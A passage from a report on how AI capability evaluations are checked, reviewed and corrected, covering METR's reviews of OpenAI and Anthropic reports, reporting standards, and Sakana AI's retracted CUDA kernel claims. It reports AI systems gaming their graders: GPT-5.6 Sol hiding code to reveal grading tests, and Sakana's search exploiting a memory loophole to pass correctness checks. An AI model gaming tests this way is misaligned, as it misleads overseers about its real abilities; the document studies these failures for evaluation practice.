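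The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluation code have version numbers, separate modules that an evaluator can swap, and documentation that includes known limitations. These make review easier, but the list doesn't include having a second person read the code. In this respect the guidance is weaker than the old Inspect Evals procedure, which required a maintainer's approval before anything entered the collection.

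The network advises evaluators to start with small runs, keep the full logs, and record the exact version of the code and the settings. It also says they should label debugging runs so that nobody later mistakes one for a final result. When they find a fault, they should decide whether to rerun the affected part and write down what they did. A team that followed this advice would have a record that others could use to check its work, if the team released it.

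One recommendation is that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, in case the provider is serving the model badly, for example in a compressed form that performs worse. This is a good way to notice a score that is too low for technical reasons. But the developer's figure could be too high, and an evaluator who kept adjusting the setup until the two scores agreed would reproduce the error.

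The advice on reading transcripts has a similar weakness. It prioritizes "failed runs or anomalous outputs", where evaluators are most likely to find errors that lowered the score. They might never read an ordinary-looking success that the grader should have rejected. The guidance partly makes up for this by recommending that AI scanners search all the transcripts for cheating and that evaluators test the scanners against human labels on a sample. The random sample of 100 in the Inspect Evals checklist is a simpler safeguard.

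The network also suggests keeping the questions used to tune a prompt separate from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The split removes the bias from scoring a prompt on the questions used to tune it, but it makes the final score noisier. On a 200-question benchmark, the final score would rest on 40 to 60 questions, so a result near 50% would have a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

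They don't rank the checks for evaluators who lack the resources to run all of them, and they say it is an open question which ones such teams should do first. Answering it would require knowing how many errors each check finds and what resources it takes, which Abbas and colleagues don't report either.

For more detail, the network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on benchmark evaluations that CAISI released in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. The last practice in the reporting part concerns "qualified claims", which state a result together with its limits. This practice is the closest these government documents come to a rule for reviewing claims.

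Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the practice but objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. Two agents may each succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails the same tasks while the other fails different tasks from run to run. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it wouldn't know when to trust the second. The comment therefore recommends that evaluators run each task several times, vary the wording of instructions, and avoid presenting a single run as proof that an agent can do a task reliably.

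They base this on their own study of 14 models, which used more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They also found that errors in an answer key especially distort measures of whether an agent knows when it is right, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from one customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

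*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a lesser-known organisation called The Box Commons, argues that the draft should say more about certification, regulation and insurance, where people without technical training rely on evaluation results. It also argues for treating behavioural safety as a separate subject. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the responses it received, so these two comments may not be typical.

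AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The international network was linking to the January version in July, and NIST's list of the centre's announcements up to early December 2026 doesn't include a final version. The list is weak evidence, because it omits the January draft too. It does include newer draft guidance from the centre on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

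### How model reports compare with a reporting standard

Outsiders can check compliance with a rule about reporting more easily than with a rule about internal review, because compliance is visible in the report. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, cover the test, the grading, the elicitation, the results, the human comparison and the conclusions.

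In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a set of reporting criteria. For most of the tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another test in the same report met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

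The omissions varied between companies. Reed and colleagues judged each of 23 criteria by the best example in any of the reports, and found that 16 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. Each company could therefore have improved its report by copying practices a competitor already used.

Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion about the model. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues wanted the reports to explain how results on several tests would combine into a judgement of higher or lower risk. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the company decided how to interpret the scores before or after seeing them.

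Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six tests, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison favors Gemini.

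The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score on a virology test, 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at this work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. After the report came out, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could still have warned readers in its report that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

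Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score the reports differently. They looked at only three reports, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and their impression is that reporting has since improved.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the results were right, and a company with a low score may have tested its model carefully but left that work out of its report. Two of STREAM's criteria come close to covering review before release. Under these criteria, reports should state how long staff had to interpret the results before the model was deployed and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

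## Records of reviews carried out before release

A few organisations have published accounts of particular reviews, describing what the reviewers saw, what they objected to and sometimes what changed. Nearly all concern outside reviewers. Colleagues who read each other's code or drafts rarely leave a public record. The organisations also choose which reviews to commission and which to disclose. A company whose report fared badly may prefer to keep the review private, and a reviewer who found nothing has little to write about. Because of this selection, the published cases can't show how many errors reviewers usually find, but they do show what kinds of error a reviewer with a given sort of access can find, and a few that reviewers missed.

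### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and further train it. A company can't recall such a model, so OpenAI wanted to know before the release how dangerous someone could make it. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do well on biology or hacking tasks, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning. It then tested whether any version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

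According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few groups outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments. OpenAI therefore asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat the experiments.

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of its paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an older model that it had already put through the procedure. The reviewers questioned the researchers for an hour and then submitted written recommendations. OpenAI received this advice before running its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so it could still change the experiments.

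METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Of the 17, seven were about elicitation, six were for additional evaluations, three were requests for information and one was for a safeguard. By METR's reading of OpenAI's model card, the company adopted nine. METR itself counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports only combined totals for all reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of them marked urgent, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests. The share of advice that a company "adopted" depends on how someone divides the advice into recommendations,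 and a request for an extra chart counts as much as a request to fix a test.

One of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3, which was close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline. A fault in the test could therefore affect how OpenAI classified a model, so METR asked for extra checks. METR reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.

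Neither organisation explains exactly what went wrong. OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites, which suggests that models may have been able to look up answers. It also added a similar test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online.

Fixing ProtocolQA lowered scores, which by itself made the models look less dangerous. OpenAI also acted on recommendations that could have raised gpt-oss-120b's scores, training it on more material resembling ProtocolQA and trying stronger scaffolding on the hacking tests. The model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached High capability.

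METR made less progress on the threshold itself. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can't confirm that a secret threshold existed before the results. METR suggested that developers share their thresholds with the public, or at least with outside reviewers, before running any evaluation that uses them.

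The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered a recommendation in scope only if it concerned elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. This ruled out a three-month laboratory study, for example, even if a reviewer thought the decision needed one. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also didn't ask about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model and releases its own version.

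METR did not run the tests either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methodology reviews can't catch implementation errors that emerge only during testing. Transcripts reduce this problem, but METR initially received transcripts from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of the urgent advice. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

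### How METR worded a surprising result

METR has also described a claim review of its own work. In July 2025 it published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they had expected the tools to speed them up and still believed afterwards that they had.

METR considered two titles for its main chart, "AI Slows Down Developers" and "Developers Overestimate Speedup". It had better evidence for the second. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero at one end, but all of it was far from the developers' own estimates. METR's staff also expected the overestimate to hold in more settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models.

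METR nevertheless chose to feature the slowdown in the title. Featuring only the finding that its staff expected to last would have made the title depend on their general views about AI. Many of them thought that AI systems were already impressive and improving quickly. If they were wrong, a title that played down the slowdown might have led readers to overestimate AI too. The slowdown was also a real, measured effect. METR felt a particular duty to state it plainly because it was in some tension with METR's earlier research, which had found that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

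METR considered using the paper's neutral title, which begins "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI", for the chart. It decided against this because people were likely to share the chart without the paper, and would draw their own conclusion if the chart didn't state one. Instead, it put the main limits in the chart's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks. Reactions to an earlier paper had persuaded METR that this was necessary. Many readers thought that paper covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a program can score. The paper had discussed this limitation at length, but METR later wished that the blog post had been clearer about it.

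The account comes from METR alone and doesn't record whether anyone on the team argued for the other title. But it is detailed enough that someone who thinks a title should state the best-supported finding could use METR's own reasons to argue that it chose the wrong one. Careful wording also can't fix a faulty analysis, and METR has had to correct a modelling mistake after release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

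Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it uses test results and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them. It reads the report, usually including passages that Anthropic plans to withhold, asks questions, and rates the evidence and reasoning behind each main claim. In the 2025 pilot, both the report and the review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). METR said that its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

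METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a later case, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would deliberately undermine people's work. Anthropic shared its draft with METR on February 11, 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then published a review of each version and a list of the objections it had dropped.

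It dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although other stages of training could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and that it should ideally do so in a form that a test could disprove.

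METR's main objections remained after the revision. Many of Anthropic's alignment tests used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous abilities also came mainly from a small staff survey. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to affect the model's release. When METR (2026) published the reviews on March 12, Anthropic had not yet updated the public report to match the March 3 version, though METR expected it to do so.

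Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

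METR looked at the staff survey more closely in its next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the report's employee survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would all have answered "unlikely". The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which could nudge people towards a low answer. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of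 a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no evidence of strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Rechecking only the worrying answers can bias a survey, just as looking for bugs only in disappointing results biases a benchmark.

One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR learned this from Anthropic in correspondence. In its March review, METR had written that all five changed their answers to negative ones, repeating the company's mistake. A reviewer can easily repeat such a mistake after seeing only a developer's summary and not the data.

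METR again published two versions of its review. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest", which the company had left out when describing the improvements that the question allowed for. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the fact that, after months of use, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

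METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with very different amounts of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, METR received the private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

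METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The private version also let METR check the wording of a public claim. The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" also fits a speed-up of 1.2, and a reviewer with only the public text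 would have had no reason to object to it.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's headline figures can depend heavily on its analysts' choices, as they did in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

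| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first method gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the third counts work that the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on METR having recognised the cheating, because any that it missed counts as ordinary success.

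METR put all three estimates in its summary and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also warned that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. This was probably the most honest way to present the result, but anyone could still quote only the estimate that suited them. A company could have advertised 270 hours, or cited 11.3 hours to argue that it needed no new safeguards, while describing its method truthfully.

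Preregistering the method would not have solved the problem. METR already had a standard method, but doubted the number it produced because the model had cheated on so much of the test that the result was uninformative.

METR still had to give an opinion on risk. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

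### What outside reviewers are allowed to publish

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions or its tone in response to the review. But it notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on unpublished information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

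The contract excerpts OpenAI has published are consistent with this. Assessors must get written approval before they publish, and anything produced with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews their work for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. That scope is broader than METR's understanding and could matter in a dispute, since people who disagree about how dangerous a model is will often disagree about the facts. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

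METR removed one passage from its gpt-oss summary at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft to describe how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear thresholds. METR says its conclusions didn't change. But the passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed, and readers can't see what OpenAI changed on that point without the draft. The summary appeared in October 2025, eleven weeks after the model's release.

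METR had also withheld material from its report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the omissions as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. He said that none of this material affected the conclusions. Readers cannot verify that claim, but they know what kind of material is missing.

Anthropic's terms have been different. It could veto publication of METR's reviews of the two February 2026 reports, though METR hoped a narrower right to redact would replace the veto. METR was free to say at any time that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic still had a veto over the October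 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who report no redactions and only minor changes.

Being able to publish both versions of a review may matter even more. Anyone can read the objections that METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions and judge whether it should have. OpenAI's rule about drafts prevented that kind of comparison for gpt-oss.

METR's contributions to Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include less detail about the review. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version (METR, 2026). The same terms applied to Claude Opus 5.5, and METR did that work unpaid (METR, 2026). METR's approval means it stood by the final wording, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

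When a reviewer gets more access, readers can end up able to check less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their work. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

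A reviewer can work with private information without redaction on that scale. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

These records also cover only a few companies. METR's list of updates up to November 5, 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic risk reports, or sections of them, and one methodology review for OpenAI, but no comparable review of a report by Google or Meta. A company that lets a critic publish may be more careful than its competitors, in which case reports without outside review could contain more errors. Or it may invite reviews mainly of work it expects to do well. The published cases don't show which explanation is correct.

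### Disputes over research inside companies

Employees usually have less freedom to publish than outside reviewers because they need their employer's permission. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made permission harder to get. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said authors had to persuade several staff members before publishing.

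One employee told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security vulnerabilities. These are mostly anonymous accounts of papers that outsiders haven't seen, so it's hard to know how often the company stops papers for such reasons.

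Even occasional blocking of papers could mislead readers. Suppose a company runs ten fair comparisons with a competitor, winning five and losing five. If managers block three of the losses, the public sees the company win five out of seven. A reviewer could check every number in the seven papers and find no errors, and would need a list of all the studies the company started to discover the problem.

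Wired reported in December 2025, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm that AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company that September, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

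Kwon makes a reasonable argument about how a company should spend its effort, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI held back unwelcome findings. According to Wired, the complaint was about what the company chose to study and release, not about false results, so checking the published papers couldn't resolve it.

Secrecy rules can also limit what employees tell outside reviewers. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

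The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

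Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid, and METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to protect sensitive technical information. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies OpenAI says they broke to judge which account is more accurate.

The dismissals could affect later reviews whichever account is right. METR learned about the missing survey answer and the faulty sabotage experiments from people at Anthropic. Employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed, and who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, may volunteer less. OpenAI's work with METR is still being published, however. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's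 system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise itself may have taken place before the dismissals.

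## Results corrected after release

Errors that pass every check before release sometimes surface when someone later reruns the code or rereads the analysis. The organisation then has to correct work that people have already read and perhaps used. Three corrections from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to show what went wrong. Sakana AI trusted a grader that its system had learned to exploit, METR fitted a curve with a term that didn't belong in it, and OpenAI published a proof with a sign error.

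### Sakana AI's faster GPU code

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write CUDA kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU). Most AI developers use the ready-made kernels that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, calls. Faster kernels would make models cheaper to train and run.

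Sakana said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company as saying the system "robustly discovered" the kernels.

The accompanying paper reported much smaller typical gains. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task is to write a kernel that produces the same output as a given piece of PyTorch code in less time. The median speed-up was 1.34 times across all tasks, and 1.52 times across the 186 where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The large speed-ups came from particular operations, such as instance normalization (381 times) and multiplying lower triangular matrices (147 times), both listed on Sakana's project page.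 Whole neural networks gained much less. Halfacree reports that two image-recognition networks ran 1.24 and 1.4 times as fast.

The system improved its kernels through a kind of evolutionary search. In each round, language models proposed several new kernels, and a harness tested whether each gave the right output and measured how long it took. The system then gave the models up to five of the correct kernels, sorted by speed, to improve on in the next round. A kernel that passed the correctness test without doing the computation would run faster than any kernel that did it, so the search would keep it and show it to the models as an example. The system also reused successful kernels as examples for related tasks, so a trick could spread from one task to another.

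Sakana later admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness test in a number of cases. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes a common trick of this sort. The harness calculates the right answer with PyTorch, then runs the new kernel and reads the result from memory. If the kernel does nothing and that memory still holds PyTorch's answer, the harness treats that answer as the kernel's and records a very short time.

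Sakana had already caught a similar problem before release, when it threw out some early results because the system was reusing output from a previous PyTorch run, according to Halfacree. So the team knew its system cheated and roughly how, but evidently didn't check the remaining results thoroughly enough to find the other cases.

Readers found the problems almost at once, because Sakana had released the kernels and anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. One kernel that Sakana had reported as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report from February 21. This was probably the kernel for lower triangular matrices, because its listed speedup of 147 is close to the claimed figure. Sakana admitted the problem that day, one day after the paper's date. In its statement, which Scrapbox's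 *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana thanked "readers, like @main_horse" for testing the kernels.

In the statement, Sakana apologised to readers, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper, but gave no new numbers. Soon afterwards, its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated*. That would make the new kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch, a range that includes the median in the original paper.

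### What the revised results were

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran an updated system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the nearly 90 tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49.

This was a new run with newer language models, so we can't work out how much of February's result was false by comparing the two averages. They still show how easily a few fake results can distort an average. One kernel in the new run had a measured speed-up of 123.6 times, which adds about 0.6 to a plain average over 200 tasks but would hardly move the median.

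That kernel exploited a badly designed task. The last steps of the task included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list contained only one number, so its share was 1 whatever the input. The model took advantage of this by writing a kernel whose output didn't depend on the compute-heavy calculation before the softmax.

A different fault explains why one kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, 51 times faster than PyTorch. The kernel gave the right answer, but the task's PyTorch code was needlessly slow because it multiplied by the whole matrix, zeros included, instead of scaling each row by one number. The abstract of Sakana's February paper had advertised a gain of at least 50 times on this operation, so part of its headline claim rested on a weak baseline, an error that would have remained even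 if the system had never cheated. METR had published a critique of KernelBench's tasks on February 14, six days before the date on Sakana's paper.

Most of the excluded tasks were removed because Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, judged their PyTorch code to be slow. A different standard for slow code would give an average other than 1.49.

Lange and colleagues also built their own benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several kinds of input. Their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when a network was producing output, but the gains were smaller for calculations needed during training. Some kernels for simple operations lost their advantage on input sizes they hadn't been optimised for. The researchers also added AI reviewers, which save computing time by screening out doubtful kernels before the slower hardware tests. In tuning, these reviewers were right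 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error, so they can't replace the tests.

In November 2025, after the correction, Lange and colleagues' project page for the original system still listed the old speed-ups of 381 and 147 times. Sakana now shows the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* at the address of its original announcement. The abstract covers loopholes in benchmarks, but not the February claims or the fact that such loopholes forced Sakana to withdraw its announcement.

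The released kernels were also still in use more than a year after Sakana's apology. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, because no other large public archive had suitable results. For each task, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and used a detector to check it for cheating. If the kernel failed, they moved on to the next fastest.

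### How KernelBench changed

Version 0.1 of KernelBench, which the Stanford group released later in 2025, includes a new guide to recognising impossible results. To multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, a GPU has to do about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format used in the example, so the job must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch took one millisecond, a kernel doing the same arithmetic could be at most about seven times faster, which anyone can work out without reading the kernel.

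The group also made many tasks bigger, because some had finished in millionths of a second and most of that was the fixed time needed to start the kernel. The running time of ReLU, a common operation, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The maintainers repaired tasks whose answer was always the same, including some with the softmax fault. They kept some of the tasks that METR had criticised, arguing that real networks contain similar operations.

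Users can now test kernels on more varied random inputs, although the old kind is still the default. The Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear as soon as it patches the known ones. It recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output.

Several ordinary checks would have caught Sakana's error before release. A code reviewer could have submitted a kernel that does nothing and seen that it passed. Someone could have rerun the ten fastest kernels in a fresh process, where no earlier answer was left in memory. Reviewing the claims would have helped even if nobody had found the exploit, because a headline speedup of "10 to 100 times" is hard to defend when the median speedup is 1.34 times.

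### METR's time-horizon model

METR's mistake was much smaller and harder to see. It affected the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. To estimate it, METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR describes the curve with this formula:

probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

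Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The slope *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a large *β*, the model passes nearly everything shorter than its horizon and fails nearly everything longer. If *β* were zero, the model would have a 50% chance on every task, whether it took a person a second or a week.

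METR meant to choose the *h* and *β* that made the observed results most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Until March 3, 2026 its code did something slightly different. It looked for the values that maximised

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − *β*²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and METR weighted it so that groups of similar tasks wouldn't count too heavily. The *β*² term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularization, to stop a flexible model from fitting noise in a small dataset. But pulling *β* towards zero only makes sense if there is some reason to expect flat curves, and METR says this penalty was "not well motivated". It made *β* smaller and the fit slightly worse, so every curve came out a little too shallow.

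A shallow curve raises a strong model's horizon because METR has few tasks long enough to defeat such a model. Most of the data lie to the left of the 50% point, and the curve has to be extended from there. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. If *β* is 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 10.1 hours. If a penalty lowers *β* to 0.55 and the curve still passes through 80% at one hour, it doesn't reach 50% until 12.4 hours. (In a real fit the whole curve shifts, and METR reports that the penalty generally lowered the 80% horizons.)

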